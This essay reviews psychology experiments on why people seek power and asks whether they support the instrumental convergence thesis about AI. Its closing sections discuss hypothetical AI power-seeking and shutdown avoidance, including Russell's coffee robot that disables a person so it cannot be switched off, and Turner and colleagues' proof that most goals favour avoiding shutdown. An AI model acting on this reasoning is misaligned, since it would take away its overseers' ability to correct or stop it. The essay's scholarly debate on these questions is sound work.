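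Participants also do not seem to have bought power for the sake of their reputation. Some knew that their partners would see exactly what they had done, while others knew that their partners would learn only that somebody had influenced their earnings. Both groups bought similar amounts of power and treated their partners similarly.

Participants also played a version in which the chooser spent real money to change her partner's points, which were worth nothing, so she could neither help nor hurt anyone. They still spent an average of 59 cents a round on control over points, compared with 60 cents on control over earnings.

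Gidseg takes this as evidence that people value power itself, but it could also count against her interpretation. Power usually means control over outcomes that somebody values, and it is hard to see why anybody would value these points. Pikulina and Tergiman's students nearly stopped paying when they could no longer decide what another person earned. If Gidseg's students wanted the same thing, they should have lost interest in the points too.

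Among participants who played for real earnings first, the malevolent and capricious types bought significantly less power over points than over earnings. Those who played for points first bought about the same amount in both versions. Gidseg suggests that they took the points more seriously because they had not yet played for money. That is plausible, but it means the similar averages partly reflect the order of the games.

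### Boredom, curiosity and pleasing the experimenter

People in a laboratory may press a button because they are bored, because they are curious about what will happen, or because they suspect that the experimenter wants them to. These explanations are more likely than they seem from the prices, because Gidseg paid each participant for only one round out of fifty. Someone who spent 60 cents in a round therefore gave up 1.2 cents on average. Her control over her partner's earnings also had only a one-in-fifty chance of counting, but any relief from boredom was certain. Boredom is plausible because spending nothing ended the round, and nobody could leave until everyone had finished.

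Pikulina and Tergiman also paid students for one randomly selected choice, but they took more precautions against other explanations. Students who did not pay had to type a few characters instead, so they had something to do either way. Everyone saw the screens in advance, which should have satisfied most of their curiosity. When the students played again at the end of the session, 82% of those who had wanted control alone were classified the same way. The best evidence that students weren't paying out of boredom, curiosity or eagerness to please comes from the charity and computer versions. Those motives should have led students to pay there too, but almost none paid for control alone.

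Gidseg's results are less secure. She included a practice round, and spending did not fall over the eleven rounds. This is evidence against curiosity as the motive for spending, but participants may still have spent out of boredom. Of the personality traits she measured, openness was the most reliable predictor of spending on power over earnings. Open people tend to enjoy new experiences, so some of them may have been experimenting with the game.

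In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) studied 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose repeatedly between ways of dividing money between two strangers, until the researchers found two divisions that she considered equally good. For one person these might be 2,000 points each, or 3,000 for one stranger and 1,600 for the other. The researchers then asked what she would pay to choose between the same two divisions for a new pair of strangers, instead of leaving the choice to another participant. Her own earnings did not depend on which division the strangers received, and she had no reason to prefer either one.

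Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41% paid to make the choice, 19% gave up money to avoid choosing, and 40% would pay nothing either way. Those who paid to choose gave up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence.

A fifth of people paid to avoid making a choice, which boredom is unlikely to explain. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people who paid more to choose tended to view army rule and strong leaders who ignore parliament more favourably. They also scored higher on a questionnaire that measures preference for hierarchy between groups. Bored or confused people have no obvious reason to differ from others in these ways, so the payments probably do reflect something about people's attitude to power.

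### A second, smaller motive

These payments may be compatible with the conclusion of Lammers and colleagues that people want power for autonomy and care much less about influence, even though the two seem to conflict. Between a quarter and two-fifths of people may enjoy deciding what others get, while most people who seek power do so for other reasons. Studies that compare group averages can easily miss a motive that only a minority has, particularly when the memory task changes people's sense of influence as little as it did in India.

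The amounts also suggest that people want power over others less than they want control over their own outcomes. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants gave up an average of 2.5% of their points to decide for others, counting those who paid to avoid choosing. Pikulina and Tergiman's control-seekers would pay $1.08, which is about 30 cents each, or 2.4% of $12.30, when spread over all the students they classified. Bartling and colleagues found a premium several times larger, 16.7%, for keeping a decision that affected oneself. The exact ratio means little, because these percentages come from different games and have different bases, and part of the 16.7% may be for control over the agent's earnings. A fair comparison would offer the same people both kinds of control. As a step in this direction, Gidseg proposes testing whether people who value options over others' outcomes also value options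 over their own.

These games also offer only a limited kind of influence. The partner receives money but doesn't follow orders, and can't object or say thank you. Gomez-Martinez and Herz deliberately leave out the ability to get one's way against someone who disagrees. People with a strong need for power may find choosing a number on a screen less satisfying than having others respond to them, so the payments may understate how much they would give for a real position. But real subordinates also complain and need looking after, which could make the position less attractive than the game.

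Even a weak taste for control could affect who ends up in charge. Capricious participants spent significantly more on power than benevolent ones, and Gidseg points out that they would tend to win if people competed for a position by spending money or effort. She adds that benevolent people might try harder if they knew that someone malicious would otherwise get the job, which could not happen in her game. The employee's firm might face the same problem if it created specialist posts. People who want only to be free of a supervisor would take those posts, so people who enjoy deciding what happens to others would make up a larger share of the remaining applicants for the manager's job.

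## Does the desire for power rise when power serves a goal?

The students who paid to set a stranger's earnings without caring about the result got only the power itself for their money. Most people who seek power presumably expect more from it than that. If so, how much they want it should depend on what they are trying to do. Goal-contingent power-seeking means seeking power to the degree that it serves an active goal, which is one a person is currently pursuing rather than one they merely have.

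Our employee may have believed for years that new staff need better training without acting on it. Then two recruits resign in the same month, and she decides something has to change. This gives her a new reason to apply for the manager's job, but only if the manager, rather than head office, controls the training budget.

### What a clean test would need

To test this, researchers would have to vary people's goals and the usefulness of power separately. They would activate a goal in a random half of participants and, within each half, make power helpful for that goal for some people and useless for others. If power-seeking depends on goals, people should try hardest to gain power when they have an active goal and power would help them reach it.

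Researchers would need to vary both whether a goal is active and how useful power is for reaching it. If they only activate a goal, people might become more energetic in general, and energetic people may want power whether or not it helps them. If they only make power more useful, they usually have to describe the position differently, and people may like the new description for other reasons. They would also need to keep pay and status the same, and check that everyone thinks the position carries the same amount of power.

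Finally, they would have to measure attempts to gain power, such as applying for a post, campaigning for it or paying for a better chance of getting it. Ratings of how attractive power is would not be enough, because people find many things attractive that they never try to get.

### Power as an opportunity or a responsibility

*The attraction of social power* (Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers, 2012) reports four experiments on how people's view of power affects its appeal. It distinguishes between seeing power as an opportunity, where people focus on the goals it lets them achieve, and seeing it as a responsibility, where they focus on how their actions affect others. For example, a manager who can assign work may think mainly about the project she can now finish, or about the colleague who will have to work late to finish it.

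*Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants imagined sitting on a sports event's organising committee and deciding on 12 measures. One was extensive security checks, which would reduce the danger of a terrorist attack but make it harder for the athletes to prepare. Some participants judged how much each measure would contribute to the event's success, while the others judged whether it was ethically responsible. The researchers then asked participants how attractive they found groups with high and low power, and also used a word-recognition task to measure their attitudes to power indirectly.

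The two groups felt equally powerful, but those who had thought about success found power more attractive. The difference was larger among people with what psychologists call a promotion focus, who concentrate on gains and achievements. Sassenberg and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that such people care most about what power would let them achieve.

These results suggest that how much people value power doesn't depend only on its amount. But the researchers didn't compare people who had a goal with people who had none. All the participants had the same imaginary event to organise, and the instructions changed what they thought about while organising it. The power they rated may not have been useful for the event. In a later paper, Sassenberg and two colleagues say that the 2012 experiments, as in their own study, described the groups as members of a large company with high or low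 power. A senior post in a company would not help anyone run a sports event. The committee task may therefore have changed how people thought about power in general, rather than whether power served their goal.

It is also unclear whether thinking about success made power more attractive or thinking about ethics made it less so. Later experiments suggest that ethics made the difference. In one described in a review by Scholl and colleagues, participants recalled a time when power had brought them opportunities, when it had brought them responsibilities, or when they had little power. They then gave a speech to a webcam while researchers measured their hearts and circulation. People who recalled responsibilities felt more powerful than people who recalled having little power, but both groups' bodies reacted similarly, closer to the pattern people show when a task seems too much for them. In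 another experiment, people given a powerful role with no mention of opportunity or responsibility reacted like those told about its opportunities.

If the same is true of attractiveness, people in these mostly Western samples already think of power as an opportunity, and reminding them of its duties makes it less attractive to them. That is compatible with both an instrumental and an intrinsic motive. Someone who wants power for what it brings should also consider its drawbacks, and someone who simply enjoys being in charge may still dislike the worry that comes with it.

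People in other cultures may see power differently. Scholl and colleagues cite a study in which participants from Western cultures associated the word "power" more strongly with words like "deserve" and "earn", and participants from Eastern cultures more with words like "duty" and "obligation". But the two views can go together. Among about 145 German students, those with more collectivist values tended to see both more responsibility (a correlation of 0.28) and more opportunity (0.24) in a powerful role.

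### When power cannot help with the goal

Scholl, Sassenrath and Sassenberg (2015), in *Attracted to power*, report two experiments that changed people's state of mind before asking them about power. In the first, 60 students guided a mouse through a maze on paper. Half led it to a piece of cheese, to focus them on gains, and half led it to a hole where an eagle could not catch it, to focus them on safety. All of them then rated a high-power and a low-power group of employees at a large company on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had led the mouse to the cheese gave the high-power group 5.6 on average, while those who had led it to safety gave 4.6. For the low-power group, the averages were 3.0 and 3.8.

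The second experiment came closer to varying an active goal. Eighty students imagined preparing to retake an exam. Half imagined that they were disappointed with their grade and could try to improve it without risk. The other half imagined that they had failed and would have to leave their degree course if they failed again. Students facing expulsion found the low-power group less attractive than the others did (3.3 against 3.9). They also gave the high-power group a higher average rating (5.6 against 5.0), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that they wanted to avoid being powerless than that they wanted power.

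A senior position in a company wouldn't help any of these students pass the exam. Scholl and colleagues think that people who feel threatened try to regain a sense of control wherever they can, even in parts of life unrelated to the threat. This resembles the finding that people want power more when they lack autonomy. If they are right, an urgent goal can change people's attitude to power even when power doesn't serve that goal, though it may still serve the goal of feeling in control. A researcher who compared only the two exam groups, and offered them a position that did help with exams, might wrongly conclude that they wanted it because it helped with exams.

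Peter Belmi and Jeffrey Pfeffer found something similar when they had working adults think about their own deaths. According to a University of Virginia article (2018), the people they confronted most harshly with their mortality said they wanted power more, especially if they were men. Belmi suggests that power helps people feel that their lives matter. That would make power a means to an end, but a very broad one, and the experiments as the article describes them didn't test whether people would still want power if it couldn't give them that feeling. They also measured what people said they wanted, not what they would do to get it.

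### Power that helps other people

Experiments can also vary the usefulness of power by changing who benefits from it. Peter Belmi and Kristin Laurin did this in *Who wants to get to the top?* (2016), a paper on why people from lower social classes are less likely to seek powerful positions. Nearly everybody, whatever their class, believed that getting ahead takes some "playing politics", such as flattering people and treating them as resources. But people from lower classes were less willing than people from higher classes to gain power this way, and consequently less interested in power overall.

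The Darden School of Business, where Belmi teaches, quotes the paper's finding that people of lower class were less inclined to seek power than people of higher class when the researchers invited participants to think of it as benefiting only themselves. The difference disappeared when the researchers invited them to think of power as benefiting their loved ones. This fits goal-contingent power-seeking rather well if people of lower class care more about helping those close to them, because a powerful position would then serve a goal they already had and give them a reason to put up with the politics.

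A gap between two groups can close because one group wants power more or because the other wants it less, so a closed gap alone doesn't show that anyone's desire for power rose. Belmi told the University of Virginia that employees are more motivated to "play the game" when they see a connection between power and helping the community they came from. But the researchers relied on participants already having the goal of helping relatives, rather than activating it in some people and not in others.

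The assumption that social classes differ in this way has also become less secure. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) tested 35 earlier claims about class with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half replicated. Claims that lower-class people focus on others while higher-class people focus on themselves replicated less well than claims about constraint, uncertainty and status. Batruch told the LIVES Centre in an interview (2025) that higher-class people often have the resources to be both individualistic and collectivist.

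That weakens Belmi and Laurin's explanation more than their result. But the class difference in ambition may not extend to politics. PoliSciData summarises a study of 13,535 people in several countries that found people of different classes about equally inclined to run for political office. Both findings could be right, because politics and office jobs reward different things.

In 2016, Monica Schneider, Mirya Holman, Amanda Diekman and Thomas McAndrew studied a similar question about women and politics. Harvard Kennedy School's *Power, Conflict, and Community* summarises their work. They first asked 413 students at an American university which goals various careers would fulfil. On a seven-point scale, the students gave a political career 5.8 for what the researchers call power goals, such as self-promotion and competition, and 4.9 for communal goals, such as helping others. The students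 then read a paragraph that described political work in terms of either power and independence or communal goals, and rated how enjoyable such a career would be.

| Description of a political career | Women's rating | Men's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power and independence | 3.23 | 3.89 |
| Communal goals | 3.70 | 3.66 |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant with the first description and disappeared with the second. About two-thirds of the change came from women giving higher ratings and one-third from men giving lower ones. If power were attractive regardless of its purpose, the description should have made little difference.

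But the two paragraphs described different activities as well as different purposes. A woman who prefers meeting constituents to fighting opponents might expect to enjoy the communal version of the job more, even if she had no goal that political power would help her achieve. And because the first paragraph combined power with independence, we can't tell which of the two readers were responding to. Finally, people who expect to enjoy a political career may still not run for office, which involves asking strangers for money and risking a public defeat.

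### Paying for a chance to lead

In *The Puzzle of Political Ambition and Prosociality*, Cassar, Pate and Rigdon (2026) measured what people would do to gain a position. They put 320 American students into groups of five and gave them a timed task of adding two-digit numbers. Each group then elected a leader for the next round. Members earned 25 cents for each of their own correct answers and 50 cents for each of the leader's, while the leader earned 75 cents per answer and a two-dollar bonus.

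A computer chose two candidates for each election by drawing from a pool of tokens. Every student started with 50 tokens and could add or remove ten for free, or pay up to a dollar to go as high as 95 or as low as 5. Paying to avoid the job therefore cost the same as paying to get it. The researchers converted these choices into a 0-to-10 score for willingness to run.

The experiment included two elections. In the second, the leader could give up to half of her earnings to the group's lowest earner. Average willingness to run rose from 6.18 to 6.44, with almost the same increase among women and men. The increase is small but statistically reliable. Students could lose real money by acting on their willingness to run, although the experimenters paid out only one of three rounds.

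The election with the power to share always came second, so something else that changed between the two elections could explain the increase. Cassar and colleagues point out that willingness to run stayed stable over repeated elections in an earlier experiment with the same procedure, which makes repetition alone an unlikely explanation. However, their students had improved at the task by the second election, from an average of 6.8 correct answers to 8.0, and each student had seen her own score. Students with higher scores were generally keener to run, so some of the increase could come from this improvement. Holding the elections in the opposite order for half the groups would have shown how much.

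Even if the new power caused the increase, it may not have done so by serving a goal. If students ran because they wanted to help the lowest earner, those who planned to share the most should have responded the most, but they did not respond reliably more than the others. They were also less willing to run in general, a pattern that Cassar and colleagues found mainly among women. On average, students planned to give away only 7.8% of their earnings. Few were very generous, so the experiment could have missed a stronger response among those who were.

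Alternatively, students may have liked having one more thing to decide. The second election offered the leader a choice about somebody else's earnings, and some of Pikulina and Tergiman's students paid for such a choice without caring how it turned out. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add an election in which the computer passes a fixed part of the leader's earnings to the lowest earner. Winning would then help that person without giving the leader any more control. If willingness to run rose as much as before, students probably wanted to help. If it did not, they may have wanted to make the decision themselves.

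### The need for power follows what is useful

Earlier research had found that people with a strong need for power like looking at submissive faces, presumably because a submissive-looking person seems easy to influence. In *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, Stoeckart, Strick and colleagues (2018) asked whether these people would still prefer such faces when submissiveness would hinder influence.

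The researchers measured the need for power in 53 students with the Picture Story Exercise. They then assigned the students to one of two teams, told them the teams would compete the following week, and had them choose leaders for both teams from pairs of computer-generated faces. Each leader would try to influence the leader of the other team. Students with a stronger need for power chose submissive-looking leaders more often for the rival team (a correlation of 0.39) and less often for their own (-0.35). They seemed to want a forceful leader for their own team and one who would give in easily for the rival team.

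To check whether these students simply liked having dominant-looking people in their own team, Stoeckart and colleagues had another 50 students choose both a leader and an ordinary member for their team. Students with a stronger need for power chose more submissive-looking members (correlation 0.28). For leaders the correlation went the other way, but it was too small to distinguish from zero (-0.19). The difference between the two choices was statistically reliable. How much students said they wanted power did not predict their choices in either experiment.

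The samples were small, and the effects were weaker the second time. If the effects hold up, they show that someone can want influence as an end and still choose the means to it according to the situation, even giving the leading role to somebody else. But Stoeckart and colleagues tested whether people choose what helps them gain influence, not whether they choose influence because it helps them gain something else, which is what goal-contingent power-seeking requires.

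### How close the experiments come

The table compares these studies with the clean test. "Partly" means the researchers changed something related to the requirement, but not the thing it specifies.

| Study | Did researchers vary whether a goal was active? | Did they vary whether power would help? | What did they measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sassenberg and colleagues, 2012 | No | Partly: thoughts of success or of ethics | Attractiveness of power |
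| Scholl and colleagues, 2015, exam experiment | Partly: a free retake or a last chance | No | Attractiveness of groups |
| Belmi and Pfeffer | Partly: thoughts of death | No | Stated desire for power |
| Belmi and Laurin, 2016 | No | Yes: benefits for oneself or for loved ones | Stated inclination to seek power |
| Schneider, Holman, Diekman and McAndrew, 2016 | No | Partly: power or communal work | Expected enjoyment of a career |
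| Stoeckart and colleagues, 2018 | No, but they measured the need for power | Yes: for gaining influence | Choice of other people for a role |
| Cassar and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes: leader could or could not share earnings | Costly attempts to become a candidate |

None of these researchers activated a goal in some people and then measured a real attempt to gain power. Cassar and colleagues come closest, because their students could pay to lead and the leader could do more in one election than in the other. They could complete the test by giving a random half of the students a reason to care about the lowest earner, such as a letter from that person to read before the election. The sharing option should then raise willingness to run mainly among students who had read the letter.

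Without such a test, we have reasonable evidence that people find power more or less appealing depending on what they think it is for. This doesn't establish that a particular goal makes people seek power, or that they lose interest when power wouldn't help. It would be surprising if this never happened, since most people can probably think of someone who took a job because of what it would let them do. But we can't tell from these experiments how often it happens, or how much of people's ambition it explains.

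### Power also changes how people pursue goals

More research has examined the reverse, how power affects people's goals. In *Getting What You Want*, Slabu and Guinote (2010) made some people feel powerful and others powerless, then gave them a goal. To see how much the goal was on people's minds, they timed how quickly people recognised words related to it. People who felt powerful recognised these words faster than other words while pursuing the goal, but this advantage shrank as soon as they finished. People who felt powerless had a smaller advantage during the pursuit, but kept it afterwards.

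In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) reviews many findings of this kind and concludes that power intensifies the pursuit of whatever goals matter to a person at the time. Powerful people start sooner, try more ways of reaching a goal and persist longer when they meet difficulties. In one experiment, they were quicker to move a fan that was annoying them. But power did not improve people's performance on tasks they disliked.

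None of this shows that people seek power because of their goals. If a survey found that managers pursue their goals more actively than other staff, people with pressing goals might be trying to become managers, or becoming a manager might make people pursue their goals harder. Both could happen at once, if someone seeks power to achieve a goal, becomes more focused on the goal once she has power, and then wants more power to achieve it. But Slabu and Guinote's participants put a goal out of mind faster when they felt powerful, so the cycle might stop once the goal was complete.

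People can also adopt a goal after they gain the power that serves it. Guinote argues that people with dominant personalities first try to gain power and can then use it to pursue other goals, typically those of their role or their own inclinations. Our employee might take the manager's job to get away from her supervisor and only then start to care about the team's sales figures. A year later, she might sincerely tell a researcher that she had wanted the job in order to improve sales.

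## Do these findings support instrumental convergence?

If our employee wants the manager's job because it would free her from her supervisor, she wants power as a means, as instrumental convergence predicts agents in general will. Many people also seem to want power as a means. This supports the thesis, but how strongly depends on which version we are testing and how closely other agents resemble people.

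### Three versions of the thesis

Thorstad calls the two claims in Bostrom's definition Goal Realization (power and similar means would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents will pursue those means). He adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (agents are likely to pursue those means so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded). The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs this third claim, but many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue those means.

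Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* explains why agents may not seek power even when it would help them achieve their goals. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would probably fail and would take time they would rather spend on other things. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know the risks, the alternatives and what the agent would have to give up, as well as the benefits.

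The human experiments bear mainly on Goal Pursuit, because they measured what people want or choose rather than what would be good for them. When students decide whether to pay for a chance to lead a group, they weigh the costs themselves, so the researchers don't have to guess them. But most of the experiments asked only how attractive power was, rather than measuring real attempts to gain it.

We have less evidence on the other two claims. Guinote's review suggests that power helps people pursue their goals, which supports Goal Realization, but Leach and colleagues found that control over others adds little freedom for people who already have enough. Participants in the experiments could gain at most leadership of a small group or control over a few dollars, so we can't learn from them whether anyone would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

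### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea behind Goal Realization into mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over the goals it might have. Their model, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states and the moves an agent can make between them. A goal gives each state a number of points, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The power of a state s is then:

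POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here R is a goal, and R(s) is the number of points it gives for being in s. V(s, R) is the largest total that an agent with that goal could collect from s onwards, with points at each step counting γ times as much as points one step earlier. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later points count for less. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the remaining total into an average per step. E is the average of the result over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how likely each goal is.

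Suppose a robot is in a corridor. At each step it can stay there or enter a storeroom, where the door will lock behind it for good. It has one of three goals, all equally likely:

| Goal | Points per step in corridor | Points per step in storeroom | Best later average, starting in corridor | Best later average, starting in storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guard the storeroom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
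| Stay charged (both have sockets) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (POWER) | | | 0.83 | 0.5 |

We can check one of these figures using a robot that starts in the corridor and whose goal is to guard the storeroom, with γ = 0.9. It gets no reward for the current step, walks in, and then collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1. The corridor has more power than the storeroom because a robot in the corridor can walk into the storeroom and do anything a robot there can do, or it can stay where it is.

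The figures depend on which goals we think likely. If we were certain that the robot wanted to guard the storeroom, both places would have a power of 1. To address this, Turner and colleagues consider what happens when the states swap points. Here, the robot would want to watch the corridor instead, which gives the corridor a power of 1 and the storeroom 0. They prove that if one state offers all the options of another under different labels, and perhaps more, it has more power than the other in at least as many of these swaps as it has less.

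They also prove that in models of this kind, most goals make it best to avoid shutdown. Suppose the robot has to choose between two one-way doors. The first leads to a single room, and the second leads to two rooms that it can move between. If it wants to be in one of the three rooms and we don't know which, there is a two in three chance that it prefers the second door. Shutdown is like the single room, since an agent can't do anything else afterwards.

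The robot is alone in the corridor, so its power consists of control over its own future, not influence over other people. That is much closer to what psychologists call autonomy, and Turner and colleagues' example of someone with little power is a person under physical restraint. But the two ideas don't match exactly. Autonomy means freedom from other people, whereas a draught that slammed the storeroom door would reduce the robot's power as much as a jailer would. Influence also counts when it's useful, so if a caretaker had the key, being able to make him use it would add to the robot's power.

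Tarsney, who works with a similar definition, points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. He imagines a group ordering a pizza, in which everyone would go along with any toppings someone suggested. Each person has complete power over the order without taking it from the others. People with this kind of power come into conflict when their goals conflict. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could get her choice only if the others were unable to block it.

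The experiments on autonomy therefore concern roughly the kind of power that the instrumental convergence thesis is about. We would have learned much less about the thesis if they had shown that people want power mainly for the pleasure of giving orders.

### Power-seeking without a drive to dominate

Critics often say the thesis generalizes a human trait to all intelligence. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots are a product of natural selection in one primate species, and being smart is different from wanting something. LeCun and Zador similarly argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal survive without making it want to dominate.

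These objections are weaker if an agent can seek power without a drive to dominate, as in Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot. He described it in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a public exchange about the Scientific American article. The robot's only reward comes from the coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables the person. If the risk of being switched off is 1%, the robot succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100% of the time if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button, although nobody has given it a survival instinct or a desire for power. Geoffrey Hinton made the same argument about subgoals when a writer for Quanta Magazine asked him whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has a survival instinct.

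Russell's robot exists only in a model, but the human experiments offer evidence from real people. Our ancestors went through the natural selection that LeCun and Zador describe, so if power-seeking depended on a drive to dominate, we should find that drive behind most human ambition. Instead, Lammers and colleagues found that a desire for autonomy predicts a desire for power, while a desire for influence does not. A substantial minority of people will pay to control what strangers receive, but only a little. A machine with no taste for controlling others would probably still have most of the reasons people seek power.

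That answers Pinker's objection by showing that an agent doesn't need a drive to dominate in order to seek power. But power's usefulness alone might not make an agent seek it with any determination. LeCun made this point in the exchange with Russell, claiming that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives. If they weren't, he asked, why do orangutans, which don't live in groups, show no domination behaviour?

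Orangutans don't seem to be a good example for LeCun. An animal that lives mostly alone gains little by controlling others, so it has little instrumental reason to try. According to LeCun and Zador's article, males occasionally fight over females, which is when dominance would be useful to them. LeCun may still be right that subgoals are weak. When Cassar and colleagues let elected leaders share their earnings, the job became more useful to anyone who wanted to help the lowest earner, but students' willingness to run rose only slightly.

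Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context, including a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while programmed systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* likewise argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals and so need not develop ambitions of their own. But people's desire for power also seems to depend on context, since it changes with how free they feel and what they think power is for. If so, an agent with conditional goals could also be ambitious whenever power would help it achieve them.

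### How often would power help?

Sometimes power doesn't help an agent achieve its goal. The robot that wants to guard the storeroom should go in immediately and let the door lock, even though that reduces its power from 0.83 to 0.5. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve its technology, the milk would arrive later. LeCun similarly said that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

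The human evidence has the same implication. The stronger the evidence that people seek power only when it serves an active goal, the less reason we have to expect an agent to seek power all the time.

Defenders of the thesis can accept all of this, because they claim only that power helps with a wide range of goals. They can add that people want capable machines for longer jobs than fetching milk. A machine that has to keep a hospital supplied for ten years always has another delivery to protect. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the 2021 paper, discussed the exchange about coffee in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, writing as TurnTrout. He complained that nobody in it had seen that they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best choice, given what we believe about its goals.

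Gallow tried to answer that question for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. On this assumption, we have no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another, and learning how much it likes one doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. So for any two plans, such as dancing the Macarena and gathering resources, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

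But when Sia has more than two options, or makes several choices in a row, some kinds of choice become more likely than others. Gallow found that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to make choices that lead to further choices. Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, illustrates the last tendency with a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, Sia should take the first only if it prefers that prize to all nine others. The chance of that is one in ten, so it will wait nine times out of ten.

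Gallow denies that this is a bias towards power, although it sounds like one. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires that makes a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to choose safety. Gallow also warns that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives without being likely. People picking a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but the chance that any one person will pick 500,000,000 is still tiny.

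A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow compares whole plans, whereas the thesis is about the steps that good plans share. Suppose an agent can make a million small changes, or use its first move to improve its technology so that every later change is ten times as large. If we pick one plan of each kind, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But the best plan for nearly every goal might still start by improving the technology. Gallow replied that such plans offer more choices but also leave more to chance, and that it is hard to know which effect would be stronger. The commenter then suggested a version with certain results and the same number of choices on both routes, so that neither effect applied.

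The commenter seems to be right about this example, and Tarsney proves a general result that supports the objection. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and also do slightly better at whatever it wants, practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the first. If a position only adds options, an agent with random goals is still more likely to choose it than to reject it.

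In practice, however, people and machines usually have to give up some options to gain others. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, and each of the others then has a one-in-six chance. An agent that would accept anything except one disaster prefers the veto, because the boost leaves a one-in-six chance of that disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it an even chance of success instead of one in three.

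We therefore have to know something about an agent's goals to know which kind of power it will seek, if any. We also can't learn from the human experiments how often power serves people's goals, because the researchers chose purposes that power could plausibly serve, such as helping one's relatives, rather than a representative sample of people's everyday goals.

### When autonomy is the goal

Another objection is that even if people want influence as a means, the end may be peculiar to humans. If people have an evolved need for autonomy, they might seek power simply to satisfy it. The participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment gave up money to keep control of decisions, which suggests that autonomy is partly an end for them. Our employee might take the manager's job because she can't bear being told what to do. A machine without that aversion would not have this reason to seek power.

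Defenders of the thesis can reply that freedom from interference is useful even to an agent that doesn't value it. A robot that waters a garden will fail if somebody keeps taking away its hose. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the same reasoning about useful means that led Bostrom to the thesis, not on the experiments. It would be just as good if people had no interest in autonomy.

The human evidence would support the reply only if people wanted autonomy more when it helped them with something else. Ecker, Imhoff and Lammers's finding about failures of self-control is some evidence that they do. But researchers have mostly treated autonomy as the goal and haven't asked what people want it for.

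### Are people a good sample?

Even if people did seek power purely as a means, they are only one kind of agent. Gallow quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who imagines a map of all possible minds with humans in a tiny circle in one corner. We would learn little about what agents in general have in common even by studying many more people.

However, people have very different goals even though they share a psychology. A missionary and a property developer may both need money and permits but agree about almost nothing else. If people wanted power more whenever it served their goal, whatever the goal was, that would be some evidence that the goal's content doesn't matter much. But none of the experiments compared a wide range of goals in this way, and a shared need for autonomy could produce the same pattern among people with very different goals.

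It's also unclear that we should compare people with a random sample of possible minds, because developers train AI systems for particular purposes. Thorstad argues that we can learn little about agents with learned values by counting possible goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of rearranging the numbers would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

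If training gives AI systems values like ours, experiments on people are better evidence about how those systems will behave. But then we should count people's scruples as evidence as well as their ambitions. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that it had learned that things besides its stated aim matter. But it was only answering a hypothetical question, and we should treat its answer as cautiously as people's own accounts of why they want power.

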